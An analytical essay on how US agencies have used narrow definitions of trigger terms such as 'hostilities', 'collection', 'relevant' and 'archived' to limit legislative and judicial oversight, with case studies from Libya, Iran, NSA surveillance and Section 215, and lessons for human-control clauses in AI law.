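# How agencies define their way around human oversight rules, and what this means for human-control clauses in AI law

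## Why an oversight rule depends on its definitions

Many laws allow a government body to act only if a person approves the act, reviews it or can stop it. A police officer needs a judge's signature to search a house, and a president needs a vote of the legislature to fight a long war. Almost all of these human oversight rules cover only certain kinds of acts, which the drafters name in a word or two, such as "search", "decision" or "hostilities". Officials who decide what the word covers therefore decide how much oversight takes place. Lawmakers are now writing similar rules for artificial intelligence, using phrases such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" in place of the older words.

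The Libyan war of 2011 shows how a definition can decide whether an oversight rule applies. Under the War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed in 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" has 60 days to win Congress's approval or withdraw them. President Barack Obama reported the Libyan operation to Congress within 48 hours, as the Resolution requires. By the 60th day, 20 May, Congress had not approved the operation, but American aircraft and drones continued to strike Libyan targets. In June, Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, argued to a Senate committee in *Libya and War Powers* that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the Resolution, so the 60-day limit did not apply and the president had not broken the law. His four factors included the narrowness of the mission, which NATO now led, and the low risk to American forces, who were not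 exchanging fire. JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution* records that the House of Representatives rejected both a resolution approving the operation and one cutting off its funding. The operation continued without congressional approval.

### The parts of a rule

An oversight rule has five parts: a trigger term, a duty, a person who must act, a record and a remedy for breach. The meaning of the trigger term determines whether the duty applies. In the War Powers Resolution, the trigger term is "hostilities", together with "situations where imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances". *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) traces the duty through two linked provisions, one requiring a report to Congress within 48 hours and the other an end to the fighting within 60 days. The president must report and withdraw, Congress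 may authorise the fighting, and the report serves as the record.

The weak part of this rule is its remedy. In Anderson's view, the main thing holding a president to the limit at the 60-day mark is the president's own sense of a duty to obey the law. Congress did set the 60 days to run from the date the report was due, so a president cannot delay the deadline by not filing it. But that safeguard, like the rest of the rule, applies only if there are "hostilities", the term that triggers it. Without them, no report is due, the 60 days never start, and there is no breach to remedy.

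### Who fixes the meaning

A legislature can define its own trigger terms, but in 1973 Congress chose not to define "hostilities". Senator Jacob Javits, a principal sponsor, admitted in a hearing that the word was vague and added that "that decision would be for the President to make". Two years later Congress asked the executive branch how it interpreted the word. The top lawyers of the State and Defense Departments replied that it meant, in general, a situation in which US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". That reply is a working definition, the meaning an agency gives a trigger term in its own manuals, procedures or legal opinions. Koh relied on this definition 36 years later and cited its long use as a reason to accept it, though no court had ever ruled on it.

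Intelligence agencies usually define their terms in manuals. Executive Order 12333, the presidential charter for US intelligence agencies since 1981, limits "collection" but does not define it. Each agency head writes procedures that define the word, and the Attorney General approves them. Lee and Perlin (2019) compared three such manuals in *What Does 'Collection' Mean?* and found three definitions. Under one, from a 1982 Pentagon manual, the military could hold information without having "collected" it. The National Security Agency used a different definition from the Defense Department, although it is part of that department.

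Lawyers inside the executive branch do not always agree either. Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told Obama that the Libya operation constituted hostilities. Koh and the White House counsel, Robert Bauer, told him that it did not. Obama sided with Koh and Bauer, and neither Congress nor a judge had any part in that choice.

Courts could correct an agency's working definition, but often they never see it or hear only the agency's account of it. One example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978 to rule on government requests for intelligence surveillance. The Chief Justice picks eleven federal district judges to serve part-time for up to seven years each, and they take week-long turns on duty in Washington. By the FISC's account, government lawyers must submit a draft application at least seven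 days before they want a ruling. A staff lawyer checks the draft against the statute, questions the government about it and writes an analysis for the duty judge, who can approve the application, ask for more facts, set conditions, hold a hearing or refuse. To approve an application, the judge must ordinarily find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target cannot take part, because knowing about the hearing would reveal the surveillance.

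Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a separate order for each target. Instead of ruling on individual targets, the judges reviewed the government's written procedures for choosing targets, handling the material and searching it. If a judge found a fault, the government had 30 days to correct it or stop. Under such a system, the court mostly controls the wording of the procedures. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance did not end. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing approvals stay in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly given a one-year approval in March. Two senators had asked the government to publish that order within 15 days, but it was still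 secret in late June. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported in November that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew the power before the newly elected Congress takes its seats.

The record of a court's oversight depends on what counts as an "application". In 2023 and 2024, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) received 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It denied 29 in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, together about a quarter of the total. These figures do not support the criticism, sometimes made, that the court is a rubber stamp. The Attorney General's annual statistics generally leave out most of this activity because they cover only final applications, and the government usually amends or withdraws a draft once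 it learns what the judge thinks.

The larger difficulty is that the judge normally hears only the government's reading of a disputed word. Congress has tried to soften this by requiring the court to appoint an independent adviser, an amicus curiae, when an application raises a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must give the number of appointments and refusals each year. A company that receives an order to assist can also contest it. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost, while a company whose name is still secret won a change to its order in 2022. According to the Federal Judicial Center, however, Congress originally set up the court of review above the FISC to hear appeals at the government's request. The government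 had no reason to appeal when the FISC accepted its reading, and the court of review had no occasion to meet until 2002.

Ordinary courts hear both sides, but a plaintiff there must show a concrete injury, and people under secret surveillance rarely can. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge Section 702 because they had "no actual knowledge" of whom the government was targeting and could only speculate that it would intercept their communications. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the justices that defendants could bring the challenge instead, because prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used evidence "obtained or derived from" the surveillance.

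*The Language of Intelligence* (Granick, 2019) describes what lay behind that assurance. From 2008 to 2013, Justice Department lawyers appear to have read "derived from" so narrowly that no defendant received a notice about Section 702. On one theory, evidence counted as derived only if prosecutors expressly relied on Section 702 material in their court papers, so they could avoid giving notice by citing another source. Verrilli learned of the practice only after press reports about particular prosecutions. The department then sent five notices. By 2017 journalists could find ten defendants who had received one, although a federal oversight board had connected the programme to well over 100 terrorism arrests by 2014. Not every arrest leads to a trial at which such evidence matters, and Granick, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, is inferring a secret definition from news reports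 and a records lawsuit. Still, the sequence is hard to explain if officials were reading the words in their usual sense. The narrow reading was also hard to challenge, because the defendants who could have done so were not notified.

War powers lawsuits fail for similar reasons, though secrecy is not one of them. Judges have dismissed the lawsuits over the 60-day limit without deciding what "hostilities" means, and individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue. Anderson thinks this could change. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs, and soldiers with orders to deploy have a stronger claim to injury than legislators do.

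### Three things that are not a narrow definition

An official who relies on a definition claims to be obeying the law, so anyone who objects has to win an argument about a word before they can allege a breach. Donald Trump's war against Iran passed its 60th day on 1 May 2026, and he has called it "totally unconstitutional" to make him seek Congress's approval at that point. If he had continued the war on that ground alone, he would have openly violated the 60-day limit, and Congress or a court could have acted on the breach. Instead, he sent Congress a letter declaring that the hostilities had ended because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April, as Axios reported in *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

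A lawful exception is different because the legislature wrote it and attached conditions. The War Powers Resolution gives a president up to 30 more days if he or she certifies in writing that the safety of the troops requires it while they are being brought home. Surveillance law also lets the Attorney General approve up to a year of surveillance without a court order if it covers only certain foreign-government channels and the Attorney General swears, among other things, that it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. Officials who use these provisions are doing what Congress agreed to. Trump does not appear to have used the 30-day extension, which would have committed him to a withdrawal, while his reading of "hostilities" came with no conditions.

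Oversight can also fail when the reviewer is careful. A judge may study an application closely and approve it on facts that later turn out to be wrong. In that case the rule applied and the right person did the work, so a tighter definition would not help, though more time, better information or a second reviewer might.

### Telling a loophole from an ordinary definition

Agencies need technical definitions and can adopt a narrow one in good faith. Lee and Perlin, who criticize the intelligence manuals, say inconsistent definitions are not in themselves unusual or alarming. Koh had a respectable case on Libya. Congress had left the word's meaning open on purpose, and the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the House minority leader had all said publicly that the president was within the law or that the Resolution did not apply.

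Motive is hard to establish from outside, and a definition adopted in good faith can still make a rule ineffective. A better test is whether the definition excludes conduct that the people who wrote the rule would recognise as what they meant to control. If it does, it is a loophole, whatever the definition's drafters intended.

The test gives a divided answer on Libya. The Washington Times (2011) asked two law professors. John Yoo thought the Resolution's drafters would have seen Libya as the kind of creeping intervention they feared, and would never have excluded more than three months of missile fire at another state's leader and army from "hostilities". Yoo also believes the Resolution is unconstitutional, so he had no wish to see it applied more broadly. Robert Chesney was more cautious, since one-sided warfare by remote aircraft was "a bit beyond" what legislators had in mind in 1973.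 The House committee's report supports Yoo, because it shows that the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered it somewhat broader. Javits's remark about leaving the decision to the president supports Koh. On balance, Koh's reading looks like a loophole, but one that Congress knowingly left open.

Iran is a much easier case. The trigger covers forces in hostilities or facing them imminently, and executive lawyers have long taken that to include any serious risk from hostile fire. When Trump wrote his letter, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, a traditional act of war, and on 19 April American forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Earlier presidents had also argued that a pause in fighting resets the clock, but mostly about strikes they could present as separate incidents. Trump, by contrast, was threatening to resume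 the same war at any moment. Anderson (2026) notes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that his administration was still pursuing the war in late November. Legislators who had just watched Vietnam grow out of a minor naval skirmish would have recognised the situation.

One weakness of the test is that legislators vote for the same text for different reasons, and some want it vague. The usable evidence is the text, the committee reports and the events that prompted the rule, and these sometimes conflict.

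### In, on and out of the loop

Rules about automated systems use terms based on a loop in which a machine takes in information, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a banking app prepares a transfer but sends it only when the customer presses "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when adaptive cruise control sets a car's speed and the driver can brake at any time. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in. An example is an airbag, which inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash.

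The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only where a person stands in the sequence. A customer who presses "confirm" without reading the amount is in the loop. So is a clerk who approves a computer's recommendations all day but has no power to reject one, an arrangement European regulators call token involvement. A driver who watches the road and could brake is on the loop, even if they trust the cruise control too much ever to do so. A rule that requires only a human in the loop therefore leaves "approve" undefined, and the agency running the system will usually be the first to define it.

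## "Collection" in US military intelligence rules

The Pentagon's 1982 definition of "collection" stayed in force for more than thirty years. It was part of the procedures that Executive Order 12333 requires for information about "United States persons" (citizens, permanent residents and most American companies and associations). President Ronald Reagan issued the order in December 1981. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law that created the FISC, takes precedence where it applies. Elsewhere, as Lee and Perlin explain, the order alone governs foreign intelligence work. The order therefore matters most for surveillance abroad, much of which the act does not cover.

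### The 1982 definition

The Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) put the order into practice for military intelligence. A unit could collect information that identified a US person only if it needed the information for an assigned function and the information fell into a permitted category, such as foreign intelligence or publicly available material. These limits applied only once information counted as "collected", which required that an employee had received it for use in the course of official duties. Data acquired electronically counted as collected only once it had been "processed into intelligible form". Both conditions use the words "only when", so an intercepted message apparently had to meet both.

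The regulation gives the example of a volunteer who brings information to an agency. The agency collects the information when an employee "officially accepts" it for use. This is reasonable because an agency cannot control what people send it, and an officer who opens an unsolicited letter about somebody's neighbour should be able to discard it without breaking a rule. The same reasoning is much weaker for an interception, where the agency chose to take the message.

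The department settled doubtful cases without outside involvement. The intelligence unit's own legal office handled questions of interpretation and referred any it could not resolve to a more senior lawyer in the department. The lawyers still had to interpret the rules in line with their stated purpose, which included protecting the privacy and constitutional rights of US persons.

### Teaching the definition

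The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, taught its staff to set aside the ordinary meaning of "collection". The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the training text through a records lawsuit, and The Intercept reported on it in 2014. The agency's *Intelligence Law Handbook*, which appears to date from the late 1990s, calls the 1982 regulation a "maze" and advises readers to "adjust your vocabulary", since the common understanding of a word could mislead them. An Army dictionary defined collecting information as gathering it. Under the regulation, staff were to think of it as "gathering, plus", where the "plus" was some act that showed an intent to use or keep the information. If the FBI passed on a file about a terrorist group, the agency had not collected it until someone put it in a report, entered it in a database or used it in some other way. Staff broke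 no rule by merely receiving information that the agency had no authority to collect.

Staff who were unsure about an item could hold it for up to 90 days while a superior decided. If the superior asked someone higher up, another 90 days began. The Intercept put the limit at six months, but an inference in a footnote, that the period restarts at each level of command, would allow longer.

The best-known excerpts make the handbook sound more cynical than it is. Staff who knew they were not allowed to collect an item had to refuse it, burn it or erase it. The regulation also defined "retention" narrowly, as keeping information that someone could look up by a person's name or other identifying data. The handbook closed this loophole by telling staff that they could not file unauthorised information on the grounds that nobody could find it by name, since that would go against the "spirit and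 intent" of the executive order. It did not include a similar correction for the definition of "collection".

### One email

Suppose a woman in Ohio emails her cousin in Berlin, and the National Security Agency (NSA) copies the message from a cable overseas. Equipment captures the signal, a computer stores it, and software searches it for names or addresses of interest. An analyst may eventually read it and put it in a report. The table shows when the email would count as "collected" under four texts, from the earliest point to the latest. The texts are the 1982 regulation, the handbook, a 2011 NSA directive known as USSID 18, and the manual that replaced the regulation in 2016. Lee and Perlin compared the last two with the regulation.

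| Text | When the email becomes "collected" |
|---|---|
| Defense Department manual, 2016 | At capture, when the agency receives it |
| Defense Department regulation, 1982 | Once it is in readable form and an employee has received it for use |
| NSA directive, 2011 | When someone selects it for processing aimed at a report or a file record |
| Defense Intelligence Agency handbook | When an employee files it, reports it or otherwise acts to use or keep it |

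Under the 1982 regulation and the NSA directive, capturing and storing raw signals did not count as collection. Lee and Perlin point out that the NSA could in theory have gathered large amounts of unprocessed material and stored it indefinitely before the directive's protections applied.

Machine search is the hardest stage to classify under the 1982 definition. Software that looks for a name has to turn the signal into text, which sounds like an "intelligible form", although the handbook calls that phrase "somewhat problematic". But no employee has received anything yet, so on a literal reading the search is not collection. *When Is Intelligence Considered “Collected”?* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes the defence analyst John Pike, who thought the wording would allow speech recognition software to build records on Americans to look for patterns. He wondered why the NSA had not simply made this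 argument instead of the "rather more heroic" legal claims it was then making.

The NSA directive can also be read in more than one way. It defined collection as "intentional tasking or SELECTION" of identified communications for further processing. Lee and Perlin take this to mean that collection requires someone to be reading the data. Under the same wording, the duty could also begin earlier, for example when an analyst enters the cousin's address as a search term. Either way, the definition excluded anything the agency had stored but not yet selected.

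One answer to Pike is that "collection" was never the only term that triggered the rules. The 1982 regulation had separate rules for "electronic surveillance", which it defined as acquiring a nonpublic communication by electronic means without consent. Those rules applied from the moment of interception, whether or not anyone had "collected" the result. The 1978 act also regulates acquisition. However, many of the detailed rules for signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals) were in a classified annex, so outsiders could not check whether they made up for the narrow public definition of "collection".

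### Clapper's answer

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, made the dispute over the word "collection" famous at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 12 March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" about millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir" and then "not wittingly", according to Truthdig's *James Clapper Says He Forgot About the Patriot Act*. That June, leaks by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had been receiving Americans' phone records in bulk.

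Clapper explained himself a few days after the first leaks in a television interview, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *DNI James Clapper Interview with Andrea Mitchell*. He compared the world's communications to an enormous library. To him, collecting Americans' data would mean taking a book off the shelf, opening it and reading it. When Mitchell asked whether he had meant archiving telephone numbers, he said no. He said he had given what he thought was the "most truthful or least most untruthful" answer, and that there were "honest differences on the semantics" of the word "collection".

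The written rules only partly supported this explanation. Clapper could have argued under the 1982 regulation that no employee had received most of the phone records for use. But the regulation did not limit collection to the contents of calls, and Wyden had asked about any type of data. Granick goes too far, however, when she writes that Clapper admitted the agencies relied on a "concocted definition". In the interview he described his own understanding of the word, and he changed his account within a month.

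In a letter to Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, posted by his office in early July, Clapper called his answer "clearly erroneous" and wrote that he "simply didn't think" of the relevant part of the Patriot Act. This explanation is hard to reconcile with his library analogy, which implies that he remembered the programme but was using a special meaning of "collection". The emptywheel post *Obviously Bogus Clapper Exoneration Attempt 5.0* mocked the changing official explanations.

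Litt (2014), general counsel of Clapper's office, tried to reconcile them in *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times*. He wrote that Wyden's staff had sent the question the day before, but Clapper had not seen it. According to Litt, the question surprised Clapper, who thought of the contents of communications, and his answer was accurate in that context. Litt added that lying would have been irrational because every member of the committee already knew about the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* accepts that last point, arguing that although Clapper's statement was false and he was wrong to make it, he could not have meant to deceive senators who knew the truth.

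The hearing was public, however, and most of the people listening did not know the truth. The office's conduct afterwards is more damaging to it than anything Clapper may have been thinking when he answered. Wyden's spokesman, quoted in Common Dreams (2013), said that a member of the senator's staff had called the office on a secure line soon after the hearing. Officials there acknowledged that the statement was inaccurate but refused to correct the public record. Litt confirmed that he had told a Wyden aide the answer was wrong, but said the office could not correct it publicly because the programme was classified. Secrecy was a real constraint, since even a bare retraction would have hinted at the programme. Still, Clapper's office knew within days that he had misinformed the public, and it left the answer uncorrected until after the leaks.

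### The 2016 manual

In August 2013 David Medine, the chairman of a federal privacy oversight board, wrote to Clapper and the Attorney General that some agencies had not fully updated their guidelines in almost three decades. In 2016 the Defense Department replaced its 1982 regulation with a manual, DoDM 5240.01. Under the manual, an agency has collected information when it receives it, regardless of how. The Ohio woman's email would therefore count as collected from the moment the NSA captured and stored it.

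Under the new definition, agencies' duty to evaluate information about Americans also began much earlier, but they had years to complete it. Defense One's *There's a Big Loophole in the Pentagon's Guide to Eavesdropping* reported that agencies could keep the information for up to five years while they evaluated it, if they had gathered it intentionally or while targeting someone in the United States. They could keep it for up to 25 years if they had gathered it while targeting someone they reasonably believed to be abroad. After that, they had to delete it unless it met the criteria for permanent retention.

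Critics focused on the exclusions. The manual does not count information as collected if it "only momentarily passes through a computer system", or if an employee views it on the internet without copying, saving or using it. Robyn Greene of the Open Technology Institute, a Washington policy group, argued that the manual made large-scale interception from internet cables acceptable as long as the agency held the data only briefly. A Pentagon spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Eric Badger, replied that the exclusions did not reduce any protection in the old rules and that the classified annex still applied.

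Some exclusion of this kind is hard to avoid, because computers constantly handle data that nobody keeps. If all of it counted as collected, the time limits and deletion rules would apply to material that no longer existed. But a filter can compare a message with a list of search terms just before discarding it. If the Ohio email went through such a filter without a match, the agency could say that it had never collected the email, although its computer had scanned it. Badger's reply was also difficult to assess while parts of the annex were secret. Greene's broader complaint, which no definition could resolve, was that Executive Order 12333 permits mass surveillance abroad at all.

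### The 2021 annex and the remaining differences

The annex that Badger mentioned dated from 1988. Its replacement, an annex to the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), took effect on 7 January 2021, and the NSA released a redacted version six days later. It uses the 2016 manual's definition of "collection", so the earlier starting point now applies to the NSA's interception. In *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*, Kris explains that the agency's 2011 directive stayed in force while the NSA revised it, but that the annex took precedence. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) then reproduced the whole manual as agency policy, changing only the references to defence intelligence units and their offices. On paper, this largely removed the difference that Lee and Perlin had found in 2019 between the NSA and its parent department.

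Lee and Perlin also found inconsistencies in how the manuals they compared used "acquisition" and "targeting". In 2014 President Obama issued a directive on "signals intelligence activities" without defining the phrase, so each agency had to decide which of its activities the directive covered. The privacy oversight board later found that the agencies had interpreted it inconsistently. The CIA brought its definitions closer to the Pentagon's when it published new procedures in 2017, but every agency head still writes separate procedures under the executive order.

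How much protection an American gets now also depends on other terms in the 2021 annex. "Bulk collection" means taking data without any "discriminants", such as an identifier or a search term. Using a broad search term to gather a very large set of messages may therefore not count as bulk collection, although the annex does require search terms to limit the scope as far as reasonably practicable. When the NSA picks up the messages of someone it was not seeking, the collection is "incidental", even if the agency expected it. Collecting the Ohio woman's email to her cousin would be incidental if the NSA was targeting him. Questions about what the annex means go first to the NSA's own lawyers, and the annex gives her no right enforceable in court.

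### Buying the data instead

The 2016 definition applies however an agency obtains information, so a file of phone locations from a commercial data broker counts as collected once the agency receives it. The definition does not settle whether the agency needed a warrant to buy the file. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden's office in a January 2021 memo that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. The agency was paying for location data from smartphones in the United States and abroad. It kept the American data in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. They had approved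 searches five times in two and a half years.

The agency had an arguable legal case. *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and the justices described their ruling as narrow. But they required a warrant because a record of someone's movements reveals so much, and it reveals just as much when an agency buys it. The agency had people review each search of the American data, but they all worked for the agency.

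Purchases also depend on what counts as "publicly available", one of the categories of information that military intelligence may collect. The 1982 regulation limited this to material such as published information, what a casual observer could lawfully see or hear, and information available to the public on request. The 2016 manual added information that the public can subscribe to or buy. In January 2022 a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence reported that this approach was out of date, because commercial data now included sensitive details about nearly everyone that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The panel urged the agencies to begin by finding out what they were buying.

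In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. The following month the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework that added safeguards for sensitive commercial data, but agencies could still lawfully buy it without a warrant. By 2026 the issue was also coming up in AI contracts. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon expressly mentions commercially acquired personal data in its ban on domestic surveillance, presumably because the word "surveillance" might not have covered a purchase.

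## "Relevant" records and the telephone metadata programme

The NSA obtained the phone records behind Wyden's question to Clapper under orders from the FISC. The government sought those orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law Congress passed in October 2001. Section 215 allowed the FBI to ask the court to make a company hand over "any tangible things", including business records. After Congress amended it in 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)".

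On 24 May 2006 the court first ordered the daily bulk delivery of call records to the NSA. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, many different judges later renewed the programme, roughly every 90 days. The records, known as telephone metadata, showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long. They did not include what callers said, subscribers' names or phones' locations.

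### How every record became relevant

In a 2006 memorandum to the court, the government argued that terrorists use telephones, so phone companies' records contain traces of their calls. Nobody can tell which records those are until investigators have a suspect's number, and if the NSA waited until then to collect them, it would lose most of the suspect's earlier contacts. It therefore had to collect the records in advance and search them later. Since the search would not work without the full set, the government argued, the full set was relevant. On this reasoning, a record of the Ohio woman calling her dentist was relevant to a terrorism investigation.

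The public first saw the court's reasons for accepting this argument after the Snowden leaks, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013). Congress had not defined "relevant", so the judge gave the word its ordinary meaning and required only that the records have "some bearing" on the investigations. The judge supported this low bar with a comparison to criminal law, where prosecutors who want a court order for the same kind of phone records must offer "specific and articulable facts" and show that the records are material to the case. Section 215 required neither. The judge concluded that the whole production was relevant "out of necessity", and also noted that the programme had never collected every call record in the United States.

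The judge accepted such a low standard for obtaining the records because strict rules limited what the NSA could do with them, and because a phone company could contest an order, though none ever had. The judge wrote that the court would not have approved the programme without the rules on use. By then the NSA had already broken those rules for almost three years, in part because of how it interpreted another word.

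### The 2009 dispute over "archived" data

The court's orders allowed "access to the archived data" only through a phone number that the NSA had good reason to link to particular terrorist groups. The agency had to be able to state the facts behind its suspicion, a standard known as "reasonable, articulable suspicion". In what the NSA calls contact chaining, an analyst could look up the numbers that had been in contact with an approved number, then the contacts of those numbers, and so on for up to three steps.

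The agency also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day a computer compared the list with the new phone records and notified analysts of any match. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them, about one in nine, had met the court's standard.

The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains how this came about. Inside the NSA, "archived data" normally meant data that had reached the databases analysts work in, not data the agency was still processing. The alert system checked the phone records before they reached those databases, so NSA staff believed the suspicion standard did not yet apply. An agency lawyer approved the procedure when the programme was starting, and stressed that analysts would still need an approved number to begin a chain in the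 archive.

The court could have corrected this reading early if it had known about it. But in August 2006 the NSA reported that every foreign number on the alert list had met the standard, and it gave the court similar descriptions until December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody caught the error. Justice Department lawyers discovered it at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009 and notified the court six days later. The NSA tried to repair the list, failed, and shut it down on 24 January.

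The government conceded that the court's orders had not authorised the alert list, but denied that anyone had meant to disobey or mislead the judges. It argued that a match only prompted an analyst to check whether a number met the standard. The NSA had issued 275 intelligence reports from the programme and found none based on a chain that started from an unapproved number.

Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), issued on 2 March, that the NSA's interpretation "strains credulity", because the court had no reason to make a central safeguard depend on which database held a record. The NSA decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so its definition made compliance "merely optional". Walton also doubted that a misunderstood word was the real cause of the noncompliance. The NSA had told him that its lawyers' approval was unsurprising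 because the alert list resembled procedures it used in other surveillance. This suggested to him that the agency had treated Americans' phone records like any other material and ignored the special rules attached to them.

Other violations support Walton's suspicion. Thirty-one analysts searched the phone records in April 2008 without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. A second automated tool had been running unapproved numbers through the records since 2006. The NSA itself said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

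The NSA's reading of "archived" was probably sincere, since it matched the agency's everyday usage and the lawyer had been careful to protect the archive itself. It was still a loophole, because the government had proposed the suspicion standard to justify holding the records of people nobody suspected, and the NSA used the alert list to check thousands of unapproved numbers against those people's calls every day.

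Walton let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security, but he barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved each request. The NSA could search without approval only if there was an imminent threat to human life, and the government then had to report the search by 5 p.m. the next business day. He also ordered the government to justify the programme's value, because it had cited only three preliminary FBI investigations in almost three years. More violations came to light that April and, as Homan and Kincaid (2014) record, again in September, after the NSA had finished a full review of its systems. By 2013 the court considered the problems resolved.

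### The appeals court's reading of "relevant"

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued over the programme in June 2013, days after the first leaks. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

The judges agreed with the government that "relevant" is a generous standard and that Congress had borrowed it from grand jury investigations. A grand jury can demand a large set of records in the hope of finding a few useful ones. In one case the government cited, a court had upheld a demand that Western Union's main agent in Kansas City hand over more than two years of applications for money orders above $1,000. But that demand covered one agent and a fixed period, while the phone orders covered nearly everyone and had no foreseeable end.

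The opinion in *ACLU et al v Clapper* rests mainly on the words that follow "relevant" in the statute, which required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation". The government had not identified one. It listed several terrorist organisations in each application and declared all the records relevant to all of them, as if there were "only one enormous 'anti-terrorism' investigation". Congress had also excluded threat assessments, which FBI agents can open without any particular factual basis, from the investigations that qualified. Gathering everyone's call records before any inquiry had begun was even further from an investigation than a threat assessment is.

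The two courts also disagreed about whether Congress had approved the programme. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2011 without changing the wording, and courts usually presume that legislators who do this accept the existing interpretation. The FISC applied that presumption because the government had prepared a classified report for all members to read before the vote. The appeals court found that the House Intelligence Committee had never shared the report with members outside the committee. Voters and interest groups, who would normally alert their representatives to a doubtful reading of a law, did not know about this one.

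The appeals court had the stronger argument. If records are relevant whenever a search tool needs the complete set, then the scope of the law grows with the agency's computing power. The judges noted that the same logic would cover everyone's financial and medical records. They suggested that hearing both sides may partly explain why they reached a different result from the FISC. They did not order the government to stop the programme, and left the lower court to reconsider whether to do so.

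### The "specific selection term"

Section 215 expired briefly on 1 June 2015, and the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* became law the next day. The Act required every Section 215 order to use a "specific selection term", meaning one that identifies a particular person, account, address or device, or uses "any other specific identifier". The term also had to narrow the request as far as reasonably practicable.

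Congress then gave examples of what would not qualify as a specific identifier. The name of a phone or internet company would not qualify by itself, unless the company was a subject of the investigation. A broad region, such as a state, city, zip code or area code, would not qualify by itself either. Without these examples, an agency might have argued that "Verizon" or "Ohio" was specific enough.

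For daily deliveries of call records, Congress used a tighter definition that allowed only an individual, an account or a personal device. Except in an emergency, the Act also required the government to satisfy the FISC that it had reasonable suspicion before it received any records, whereas the old orders had required such suspicion only for searching records the NSA already held. The companies kept all other records, so the meaning of "archived" no longer mattered.

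The blog emptywheel had complained that an earlier version of the bill kept the phrase "relevant to" and with it the FISC's stretched meaning. The final Act kept the phrase too, but it also required the government to have a valid selection term, so a broad reading of "relevant" was no longer enough by itself to obtain everyone's records. The vaguest remaining terms were "reasonably practicable" and, for records other than daily call records, "any other specific identifier".

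Other provisions dealt with the secrecy that had protected the old interpretation. The government must review for release any FISC opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, including a new reading of "specific selection term", although it can publish a summary instead if national security requires it. The Act also created a panel of at least five outside advisers to the FISC. An adviser sees the material that the court considers relevant to the task, but the government can withhold anything privileged. The FISC must also refer a legal question to the court of review if it decides the question warrants a second opinion, so review no longer depends on the losing side appealing.

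### Forty targets and half a billion records

The bulk programme ended on 28 November 2015. Annual figures from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) show that its replacement still collected very large numbers of records. The table also includes the 2018 figures that the trade magazine FCW reported.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
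| 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 | About 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 | About 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | More than 434 million | About 39 million |

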